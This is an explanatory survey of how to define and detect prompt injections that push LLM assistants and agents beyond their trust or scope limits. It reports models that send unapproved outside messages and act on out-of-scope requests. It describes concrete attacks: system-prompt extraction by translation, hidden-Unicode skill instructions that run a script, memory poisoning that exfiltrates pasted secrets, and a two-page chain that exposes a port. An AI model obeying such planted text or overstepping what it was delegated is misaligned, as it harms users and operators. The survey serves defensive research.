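# Detecting prompt injections that exceed an LLM deployment's trust or scope limits

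## What limits does an LLM deployment have, and how can a text break them?

A prompt injection is text that gets an application built on a large language model (LLM) to do something its operator or user never authorised. The text may be a message typed into a chat window, or a sentence in an email, web page or file that the application reads. The term dates from 2022, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes guidance on software security, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for LLM applications. Crude injections tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a filter can look for that phrase. Others read like ordinary correspondence, and are a problem only because the application should not have acted on them during the task it was given.

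A *deployment* is a language model together with its operator's instructions, its tools, its users and the data it can reach. The *operator* is whoever builds or configures the deployment and sets its limits. An *agent* is a deployment that calls tools in several steps to carry out a task.

A company might give its staff an assistant of this kind that can read mail and files and send mail. A purchasing manager asks it to summarise the week's supplier mail. In one email, an outside sender confirms a shipping date, thanks the team, and politely asks for the current supply contract to be forwarded to a colleague who is preparing the renewal. The email contains no hidden text and doesn't mention AI. If the assistant reports the request in its summary, it has done what the manager wanted. If it finds the contract and sends it, an outsider has obtained a company document by asking for it in an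 email.

Attackers already target such assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The contract request has no hidden instructions, so a detector can't use concealment as a clue.

### One stream of text

When the manager sends the request, the application builds the model's input from the operator's instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the manager's message, in that order. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured output that names the mail search and its settings. The application runs the search, appends the emails to the input, and runs the model again on all of it. Each round adds text, and when an agent reads mail, much of that text comes from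 strangers.

Labels mark which passages came from the operator, the user or a tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions, with no matching separation in the model's architecture. The model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and has to infer which passages carry authority. The paper cites research that traces injection to role confusion, in which a model infers a passage's source from how it sounds rather than from its label.

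SQL injection exploits a similar fault in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the visitor's input in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that an LLM has no such slot because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some text as data, or train the model to discount instructions in it, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

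### Trust limits and scope limits

A *trust limit* is a rule about which sources may give the deployment instructions or settle a given decision. In the example, the operator and the manager may instruct the assistant, but a supplier may not. The supplier's email still counts as evidence, so it can settle which shipping date the supplier promised, but not who receives the contract.

A *scope limit* is a rule on which tasks the deployment may perform and which data and tools it may use, in general or for the current task. The assistant may send mail in general, because staff sometimes ask it to. But summarising supplier mail only requires reading that mail, so the contract files and the send function are outside that task's scope.

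Forwarding the contract breaks both limits, but a text can also break just one. A customer who gets a shop's support chatbot to write a history essay breaks only the scope limit, because the chatbot is supposed to take requests from customers but not to write essays. If a supplier's email leads the assistant to leave late deliveries out of the summary, the trust limit is broken because an outsider has decided what the manager learns. The assistant has still stayed within its scope, since it read only the mail it was supposed to read and produced only a summary.

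People rarely write down the scope of a single task, which is why the manager did not add "and do not send anything". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, attributes much of the difficulty to the fact that a plain-language request states a goal, while software can enforce only explicit bounds on operations, objects, recipients and time. Ordinary access permissions do not supply the missing bounds, since a standard permission to send email specifies neither the task nor the recipient.

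### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a *direct injection*, the user types text that goes against the operator's limits. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2023 case in which someone told a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and the chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe. In an *indirect injection*, the text is in outside content that the deployment reads for someone else. They also list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from the victim's private channels. The contract request is also an indirect injection. Either kind of injection can be disguised or plain, because the terms describe only how the text reaches the deployment.

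A jailbreak is an attempt to get generally harmful content out of a model, such as instructions for a violent act. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues class jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection, but the two leave a detector with different work. Instructions for violence are objectionable in any deployment. A supply contract is a harmless document, and forwarding it would be correct if the manager had asked. No inspection of the content can settle the matter without knowing who asked and what the task was. (Definitions also differ on whether a polite request from outside counts as an attack at all.)

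### The confused deputy

The assistant is in the position of a *confused deputy*, an older security term for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The supplier cannot open the company's files, but the supplier's sentence gets the assistant to use its access to them.

Surapani and colleagues describe such a failure in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a request for a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the call. The payment service can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call, and neither could a mail server in the contract example.

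They conclude that an injection's severity depends on the authority the agent has within reach at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so they can only limit the damage. David C also passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. With supplier mail in its input, the assistant could then do only what a supplier may do. This would stop the contract from leaving the company, but it would also block some things the manager might reasonably want, such as answering a supplier with an attachment from the company's files.

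### Why the model cannot keep the limits alone

Developers have tried to train the missing boundary into the model. Instruction-hierarchy training, which dates from 2024, ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything returned by a tool or web page. The model trains on examples where these conflict until it tends to favour the higher rank. The method made models more robust, and developers still build on it, but it produces a learned tendency whose strength varies greatly between models.

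*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld the operator's rules against a user's request 84.6% of the time, and the user's task against instructions in tool content 69.6% of the time. They resisted injected text that asked them to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but resisted text that asked them to misreport a source only 45.4% of the time. This suggests that an injection is more likely to make a model distort a summary than forward a contract. Average resistance to instructions in tool content rose from 63.4% when the operator's instructions had no warning to 76.2% when they had a detailed one.

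The broadest recent test is Nevan, an audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues. It covered the 363 text models that OpenRouter, a service offering models from many developers, listed on 6 October 2026. Each model received operator instructions containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then wrote to each model as a user and tried to extract the code. Only an exact copy of the code in a reply counted as a leak. Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) leaked the code, 50 did not, and 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio.

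Many of these leaks took no hostile wording. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, and a request to rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code as written, was enough for 67 more. Testing stopped for each model after its first leak, so these counts do not show which request works best. A leak is evidence that a model put a user's request above an explicit rule from its operator at least once. The code had no stated meaning, so a model that leaked it might still protect something labelled as a password. If a model did not leak the code, that shows only that these attempts failed.

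The 82% also includes many small and old models. The 50 models that didn't leak their codes included all the GPT-6 models in the catalogue, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. But GPT-5.4, which is not an obscure model, leaked its code, even though at a medium reasoning setting it had scored 98.3% at upholding operators' rules against users in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. A high score on a fixed set of conflicts gives limited assurance against someone who can keep trying.

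OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, against OpenAI's own automated attacks, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, upheld higher-ranked instructions against users 99.99% of the time and resisted indirect injections 99.79% of the time. But after testing the model on 1,810 selected attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a figure of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies' figures may come from different sets of attacks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

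Astra can also overstep its limits when the task itself is confusing. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Even when Astra had a policy on when to ask the user first, 3.0% of runs ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or message.

These low rates may be good enough for a summary that a person will read anyway. Sending a contract is different, because nobody can recall it and the attacker can try again. Surapani and colleagues give two more reasons for not leaving the decision to the model: nobody can verify its compliance against every possible input, and its choice leaves no auditable record of a policy decision. They would keep the training, since it reduces bad proposals, and have separate software decide whether a proposed call goes ahead.

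### Four places to look

After the supplier's email arrives and before the contract goes out, a detector can examine four things: the incoming text, the model's internal state, the origin of the data and the proposed action.

A *text screen* checks content by its wording alone, using rules or a trained classifier. It can catch an email with a command for AI assistants to ignore their instructions. The wording of the contract request provides very little evidence of an attack, because honest suppliers write such sentences too.

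The model's internal state is the set of numerical activations it computes while processing the input. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) offers some reason to examine it. The paper tested eight models on conflicts between operators' and users' instructions. Some models favoured the operator, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by whether an instruction came from the operator or the user. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, yet its activations encoded which instruction it would follow. A detector with access to activations might show that the assistant is going to follow the supplier's instruction before any tool call appears. The conflicts tested so far concerned formatting, wording and style, and it remains open whether anything similar holds for a request to send a contract.

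Software outside the model can attach a *provenance label* to each piece of data, a tag that records where the data came from and how far that source is trusted. The supplier's request to forward the contract would be labeled as coming from an outsider, however politely it was phrased. The label alone is not enough to determine whether the assistant is about to act on the request or only report it.

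The remaining option is a *policy check* on the model's actions, which compares a proposed tool call with rules on what the task or deployment permits. Mailing a contract to an outside address during a summarising task fails this check, whatever led the model to propose it. A summary that omits the late deliveries still passes, because the manager's task required every tool call used to produce it.

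## When does an instruction in outside content count as an attack?

The supplier's request for the contract and the oven temperature in an online recipe are both instructions from outside. A detector needs a definition that separates the two. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which classify some ordinary cases differently.

### An instruction hidden in data

The usual definition of an attack depends on where text appears in the model's input. The standard formulation, as *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) calls it, divides the input into the operator's system prompt, the user's message, and data such as documents and tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat everything else only as data. An indirect injection is attacker-written text in the data that the model treats as an authoritative instruction, so that its response breaks the operator's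 policy or departs from what the user intended.

This formulation includes an attacker and a thwarted intention, but a filter that reads an email on arrival can observe neither. In practice, the filter has to use the cruder test of whether the data contains an instruction.

The contract request rightly fails that test, but so does much harmless text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells visitors to log in first. It includes 60 tasks that an agent can finish only by following at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, could not tell these instructions from malicious ones, and task completion fell to nearly zero. Earlier test suites contained few helpful instructions, so a defence could score well by ignoring everything that looked like an order.

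Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document can also depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a given address. The agent should only report the line if the user wants a summary of the document, but should follow it if the user wants the document's instructions carried out.

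Some attacks contain no suspicious instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is routine, so whether it is an attack depends on whether the department head really approved it. A defence that ignores every claim in such emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

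One fix is to write down the exceptions. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a monitoring model the user's task, the proposed action, the outside text that most influenced it, and a list of rules. One rule describes an injection as text that instructs the agent in a way that takes control away from the original task. Another exempts benign instructions that the task requires, which handles the checkout page well.

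They also suggest a custom rule that treats any instructions in Alice's email as benign if the task is to read an email from Alice. In the running example, that rule would clear the contract request, because the manager asked the assistant to read the supplier's email. But asking an assistant to read an email doesn't authorize it to follow the instructions inside. Chang and colleagues point out that even a source the operator trusts has only the authority that the user's task and the operator's policy give it.

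### Source and action together

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a paper from March, combine two questions: who gave the instruction, and does the resulting action serve the user's task? An indirect injection occurs when

∃ s ∈ L(x) : s ∉ Sₐᵤₜₕ  and  Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0

In words, at least one source of the instruction is unauthenticated, and the action does not serve what the user asked for.

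| Symbol | Meaning | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| aₜ | The action the agent takes at step t | Mailing the contract |
| x | An input that the agent followed as an instruction when it chose aₜ | The request in the email |
| L(x) | The sources that x came from, each written s | The outside sender |
| Sₐᵤₜₕ | The users and system processes authenticated at that moment | The manager and the operator's own systems |
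| o₀ | The objective of the user's original request | Summarise the week's supplier mail |
| Trₜ₋₁ | The actions and results so far | The mail search and the emails it returned |
| Hₐ | 1 if the action serves o₀, given what has happened so far, and 0 if not | 0 |

Mailing the contract meets both conditions, so it is an injection. Now suppose a user tells a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe calls for a 350°F oven. The website is unauthenticated, but setting the oven to that temperature serves the user's objective, so Hₐ is 1 and there is no injection.

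A recipe can also name the payment card to use. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks for tonight's ingredients, and the agent pays with the card named in the recipe. They treat this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also hold that paying serves the shopping task, which makes Hₐ equal to 1, so the case doesn't count as an injection under their formula. It also passes their combined test for a secure action, which allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. As they stand, the formula and the example contradict each other.

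The late deliveries raise a similar problem. If a supplier's email gets the assistant to leave them out, the assistant has still written the summary the manager asked for, but a worse one. A yes-or-no judgement of whether it served the manager's objective depends on how specifically one describes what it did.

A malicious request from inside the company can fall outside the definition of an injection. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker within the organisation who sends the same malicious email that an outsider might, in a system that trusts internal senders. If the operator counts colleagues as authenticated sources, the email does not meet the first half of the formula and so is not an injection, even though the manager asked only for a summary. A system that also enforced the separate requirement that actions serve the task would still stop the action, but would not classify it as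 the result of an injection.

### Four properties of a secure action

In July the same group published a position paper that draws the line elsewhere. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent's action is secure only if four properties hold at every step:

- *Source authorisation*: whoever issued the command has the deployer's authority to issue it. A public web page that tells a research assistant to delete its stored summaries has no such authority, even if the text claims to come from an administrator.
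- *Task alignment*: the agent's overall objective is one that an authorised party has sanctioned. A support agent asked why one user cannot log in breaches this if it starts rewriting password rules for other people in the organisation.
- *Action alignment*: each action serves the objective the agent is currently pursuing. A grocery agent breaches this if it sticks to its shopping but adds a blender that the budget doesn't cover.
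- *Data isolation*: information stays within the boundaries between users, sessions, tasks and levels of privilege. A legal assistant breaches this if it learns a sealed witness's identity on one case and reveals it to an attorney on another.

Mailing the contract breaches source authorisation because the supplier is not allowed to give the assistant orders. It breaches task alignment if the assistant has stopped summarising and started helping with a renewal. It also breaches data isolation because a company document has gone to someone with no right to it. Oddly, the email passes action alignment if the assistant has adopted the renewal as its objective, because mailing the contract serves that objective. The paper accepts this result but gives the pass no weight when the objective itself is unauthorised. The March formula compared the action with the user's original request, so the same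 email failed under it.

Of the four properties, only source authorisation now defines indirect injection. The payment card example therefore counts as an injection again, since a website chose the card. Read literally, the definition would also cover the oven temperature, unless a user who says "follow this recipe" has thereby authorised the website to give cooking instructions. That reading seems sensible, but it means that a user can authorise a website to give some instructions, such as the oven temperature, without authorising it to give others, such as which card to use.

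The paper also has evidence against judging actions by how dangerous they look. One author went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two widely used test suites for agents, and for each task found a routine situation in which a user might request the same action. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address looks like theft, but it also happens when an agency prepares a visa application. Only one person judged how plausible these situations are, though the visa example is easy to imagine.

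### Authority over a decision

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a November paper from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) define authority separately for each decision. They count outside content as an indirect injection when it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source is not authorised to determine. The content need not be a command, because an outsider can steer a decision just as well with a false rule, a false account of the current situation or a false warning about consequences.

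In their main example, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99, perhaps by stating that policy adds the cost of a $175 repair. If the agent believes this, it still resolves the dispute using the refund tool, and only the amount is wrong. This is *task tampering*, an attack that corrupts the task in progress without replacing it.

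They call a case an indirect injection when three conditions hold:

1. The attacker controls content that the agent meets while doing the legitimate task, and writes it using only what someone in that role could know or make up.
2. The user's request fixes the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it and that the agent can see, and the attacker is after a different result.
3. Accepting the content would lead to a harmful outcome specified in advance.

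The condition about who settles the decision also separates injection from misinformation. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that reason. In the running example, a supplier who gives a false shipping date is misinforming the manager, because the supplier is entitled to state when it will ship. Detecting the lie requires independent evidence, such as a carrier's tracking record. But the manager decides which deliveries the summary mentions, so an email that gets the late ones left out is an injection, whether it asks for the omission or falsely claims that the manager already knows about those deliveries.

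The definition is harder to apply than it looks. Two annotators independently checked 111 draft cases against its conditions. They agreed about the attacker's content in 92.8% of cases and about the harm in 98.2%. They agreed about whether the user's request settled the decision in only 84.7%, even though the researchers had written the requests to make that clear. The researchers revised or discarded the disputed cases and kept 90.

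Ordinary requests are vaguer. The manager didn't mention contracts, so no record or procedure explicitly specifies who may have one. Zhang and colleagues accept that context can show that a source has exceeded its authority even if the user never stated the limit, but they left such cases out of their tests because an agent may be unable to verify the context when it has to decide. The contract request therefore fits their general definition easily, but it is less clear whether it meets their three conditions.

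### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their test from a theory of privacy. Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its setting. A test result may properly pass from a laboratory to a patient's doctor and not to the patient's employer, although the content is identical. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to any action an agent might take:

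- The *sender* is whoever originated the request. For the contract, this is the outside supplier.
- The *receiver* is whoever gets the result, here the colleague said to be preparing the renewal.
- The *subject* is the party whose data or interests are at stake, here the company.
- The *information type* covers both the data and the kind of action, here the mailing of a supply contract.
- The *transmission principle* is the authority under which the action goes ahead. For an agent, this means what the user delegated, and the manager delegated reading and summarising.

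Mailing the contract is inappropriate because of the transmission principle. If the manager had told the assistant to send suppliers whatever they need for renewals, mailing it might have been appropriate, even with the other four parameters unchanged.

The paper's test isolates this parameter using 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause. In one version, the clause claims that the assistant has authority to act, for instance to send an acknowledgement. In the other, the clause is an ordinary request or remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Each email appears once with a user request that allows only reading and once with a request that allows a reply.

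Under the read-only request, the assistant should have sent nothing, whether or not an email claimed authority. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The false claim added about four percentage points, so most of the error came from the model disregarding what the user had delegated. When the user did allow replies, the model sent them more than 97% of the time.

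A single message can also carry several flows, which must be judged separately. In the supplier's email, sending the manager a shipping date is appropriate, but the request for a contract is not. Accepting or blocking the email as a whole would either disclose the contract or keep the date from the manager.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the model to do an authorised internal job and to send an outside contact a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. None of the emails contained a forged approval or a persuasive argument. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of scenarios.

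An agent often has to infer what a user has delegated. In another set of scenarios, a user authorized a sender to make one kind of request, and the sender then asked for something outside that authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests when it had no request history, and 7.0% after seeing a few legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. Filling in the five parameters is therefore no easier than determining the underlying limits.

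Filling in the parameters may not be enough either, because the agent still has to judge whether the action serves the user and protects other people's interests, and it may have to rely on claims it cannot check. For example, the supplier might add that the manager approved the transfer last week. Mailing the contract is then appropriate if, and only if, that is true. (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this problem to make a broader argument about the limits of any defence.) Under Amazon's conditions, a record of approvals would settle the matter. Without such a record, the agent can use contextual integrity to see that the approval matters, but not to find out whether the manager gave it.

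### Untrusted text that reaches trusted data

Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outside email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak information from an employee's files and messages, an attack it named EchoLeak. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) classes the attack as an indirect injection but proposes a narrower term, *LLM scope violation*, for cases where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

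The reasoning comes from the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access it needs. An assistant that breaches this principle for an outsider is a confused deputy. Ravia compares the term "scope violation" with "stack overflow", a name for a specific kind of memory error, which helped engineers build a protection against that kind of error. "Scope" here means what an untrusted input may reach, which is narrower than a scope limit on the deployment's tasks, data and tools.

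The contract request is a clear scope violation once the assistant has opened the contract. The payment card case is also one, because text from a website made the agent use the user's stored details. The inflated refund is not a scope violation, because the buyer wants the agent to ignore the trusted record, not use it. The omission of late deliveries isn't one either, because it involves only supplier mail. The term is therefore much less useful for describing corrupted decisions than data theft.

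Ravia also states the principle more broadly, saying that an outside email should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. Like David C's rule on dropping privileges, this would block useful work, such as comparing the price in a supplier's email with the price in the contract. The user's consent makes that comparison legitimate, but users seldom give consent file by file.

### When the user oversteps

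A check on the source doesn't flag a direct injection, because the instruction comes from the user. Siu and colleagues classify it in both of their papers as a breach of task alignment, because the user's request conflicts with limits that the operator set. In an example from their March paper, a customer asks a service agent to explain a confidential pricing algorithm. An internal auditor who made the same request might be entitled to an answer.

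An injection's content can be harmless, as with the shop chatbot's history essay. Damianakis and Psounis count a request that makes a translation tool write code as an injection, but the same request would not be one if the model had no operator's instructions to override.

A user may not know that a limit exists. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms, but it would be strange to call the question an attack. A detector that enforces the operator's scope can ignore the user's motives, because the assistant should decline either way.

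*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measures *operational safety*, which is how well a model accepts requests that belong to the assistant's purpose and refuses those that do not. The researchers gave 20 open models the instructions for 21 specialised assistants, with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and asked them general-knowledge questions outside those roles. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of those that another model had reworded to look relevant to the assistant's job.

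These rates are probably out of date, since the models are from 2025. Refusals alone are also a poor measure, because a model that refuses many disguised questions may refuse many legitimate ones too. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76.44% of the disguised English questions, by far the best result among the larger models, but accepted only 73.14% of the legitimate ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost every legitimate question but refused only 4.21% of the disguised ones.

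Reports from real companies are less reliable. Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, reports that developers connected Chipotle's customer-service bot to a coding tool and used it to write software until the company changed the product. This is hard to reconcile with Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, in which a Chipotle spokesperson said that an earlier viral post was doctored and that the bot can't write code. Fast Company does accept that users got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to do work unrelated to shopping. Whether such use breaks the law is a separate question from whether it exceeds the deployment's limits. A lawyer whom Wright interviewed thought that using a public bot off-topic involved no hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples.

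### What a detector has to know

The definitions of indirect injection agree about the contract and diverge on the other cases.

| Definition | Contract mailed to an outsider | Oven temperature from a recipe the user chose | Payment card chosen by the recipe | False refund rule from a buyer | What a detector must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The text |
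| Unauthenticated source and unhelpful action | Yes | No | No, by the formula | Depends on how finely one judges the action | What caused the action, its source, and the user's objective |
| Unauthorised source alone | Yes | No, if the user's request authorises the recipe | Yes | Only if the claim counts as a command | What caused the action, and who may command what |
| Authority over the decision | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Which source settles each decision |
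| Contextual integrity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | All five parameters, and whether claims about them are true |
| LLM scope violation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Which inputs and data are trusted, and what the user agreed to |

The test for an instruction in data is the only one that can run on an email by itself, but it misclassifies the recipe. The two definitions from Siu and colleagues require a detector to work out which input caused an action, and no log records this. Siu and colleagues describe the functions in their formula as ideals that real systems can only approximate. AgentWatcher's approximation picks out a few influential passages using attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each part of the input fed into its output. To approximate whether an action serves the task, systems usually use another language model as a judge.

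People can write down who or what has authority over a decision, at least for a narrow deployment. In the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues simulate, the platform's policies, its verified data and the original listing all outrank whatever a buyer or seller claims. An operator who runs a refund desk could draw up a similar ranking. This would be much harder for a general office assistant, which might handle a supply contract one day and a medical certificate the next, with a different person entitled to decide about each.

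## In what ways do injections differ, and why does it matter to a detector?

Which detector can catch an injection depends on how the injection works. A check on tool calls can stop the supplier's email that asks for the contract, but not the one that makes the LLM leave late deliveries out of the summary.

Chang and colleagues (Microsoft and two universities) describe how injections differ along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They included a dimension only if no other fully captured the distinction and if moving an attack between its categories changes whether a defence works, what it must observe or where it must intervene. They classify an injection together with the user's task and the system it reaches, so the same text can get different labels in different deployments.

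| Dimension | The two categories | What one must know to assign the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | One piece of attacker text, or several that work together | The text |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding, translation or reassembly | The text, and who is reading it |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or active only if a stated condition holds | The text |
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy |
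| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | The text, and what the user's view displays |
| Change to the agent's state | None, or a lasting change such as a stored memory | The text, and what the agent keeps between tasks |
| Topic relation | Off or on the topic of the user's task | The text and the user's task |
| Intended effect | Different actions, or the same actions with different content | The text, the user's task and the available tools |
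| Completion of the original task | Disrupted or preserved | The text and the user's task |

A detector can judge only fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality from the text alone. The two supplier emails match on all three. They also match on the next three, since both come openly from an untrusted sender and leave nothing in the assistant's memory. They differ only on the last three. The contract request is off-topic, adds an action and leaves the summary intact, while the other email is on-topic, changes only content and spoils the summary. A detector can't identify these differences without access to the manager's request.

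Labelling a known attack is also easier than detecting one, because the labels describe what the attacker intended and the labeller already knows which passage is the attack.

### Properties of the text

An attack split into several pieces defeats a screen that judges each input separately. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on a security blog, describes a tool with which the coding agent Devin can open a port on its machine to the public internet without a human in the loop. In the attack that Chang and colleagues classify, one web page got Devin to serve its files on a local web server and visit a second page. The second page got it to open that server to the internet and leak the address. To recognise the plan from the text, a detector would have to connect the two pages. (One piece of text can also cause a long series of actions, but that doesn't make the attack fragmented.)

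An injection's interpretability depends on who reads it. For example, only some reviewers can read an instruction written in Polish. In one case, a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text but ran an encoded version that came with instructions for decoding it. A small classifier may be unable to read an encoding that the agent can. But a filter can reject anything that looks encoded, and a plain instruction may pass because it looks authorised.

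A conditional injection is an instruction to act only if some condition holds, such as the user asking the agent to pay an invoice. Some detectors run the agent again with the user's task masked, or give it a test task with a known answer, and check whether the outside text changes its behaviour. If this trial doesn't meet the condition, the injection has no effect and the text appears harmless.

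### Properties that depend on the system

Provenance labels help most against text from sources that the system distrusts. An attacker who gets text into a trusted source avoids every restriction that applies only to untrusted ones. Hiding the text defeats a different safeguard, human review of the source. Text hidden in one view may be visible in another. For example, a browser doesn't display comments in a web page's code, but a filter that scans the code can still check them.

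Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes an injection that combines a trusted source with hidden text. A skill is a file of instructions that gives an agent a new capability, and the agent loads the whole file when someone invokes it. The blogger took a skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which some models can read. When the blogger invoked the skill in Claude with automatic command approval on, the agent followed the hidden instructions and ran a command to download and execute a script.

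A very simple detector would have caught this file, even though a provenance label would have marked it as trusted and a careful human reader would have found nothing wrong with it. The blogger wrote a scanner that raises an alarm at more than ten consecutive invisible characters of this kind. Two public skill collections contained some invisible characters, mostly from ordinary emoji, but no hidden instructions. When the blogger repeated the demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code detected the characters and refused to continue. The claude.ai website had no such protection for skills at about that time.

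An injection that changes the agent's lasting state is harder to contain, because deleting the original text no longer stops it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein had an instruction buried in the middle. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one and ended by asking whether the information was helpful. A reply of either yes or no met the injection's condition, and Copilot saved a false preference to its memory. In later conversations, whenever the user pasted a password or code, Copilot displayed a page preview that sent the secret to the blogger's server.

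A check on the summary would have passed it, and a check for actions in that first turn would have found none. Copilot wrote to its memory one turn later, right after an innocent reply. A detector that traced the new memory's wording to the document rather than the user could have caught the attack at that point. Detection became much harder afterwards because the stored rule was phrased as something the user wanted. Chang and colleagues point out that restrictions on untrusted sources can cover the document but not the rule, which may later return to the model's input as trusted guidance.

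Investigators would also have had little evidence. Microsoft's documentation stated in April 2026 that changes to memory produce no audit log entries, though the user could see a small notice that Copilot had updated its memory. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025 and closed the route through the preview in March 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the security firm Varonis has since found a chain of flaws in Copilot that also relied on poisoned memory.

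### Properties that depend on the user's task

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice. An off-topic injection might replace the summary with an advertisement, while an on-topic one might get the agent to report a lower total. A defence that fixes a plan of permitted actions in advance can block some off-topic requests, but reporting a lower total requires no action outside the plan. To catch it, a text screen has to distinguish the injected instruction from the invoice's legitimate content about money.

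An injection's intended effect determines whether checking tool names is enough to detect it. If the injection adds a payment that nobody requested, the check catches it. If it only changes the account number in a payment the user requested, the tool name is still correct and the check misses it. The inflated refund described by Zhang and colleagues is of this second kind. An injection can also do damage without any tool call. In one documented case, text in a spreadsheet cell caused a command-line assistant to put control characters in its answer. The macOS Terminal program interpreted them and sent out a network request containing data from other rows.

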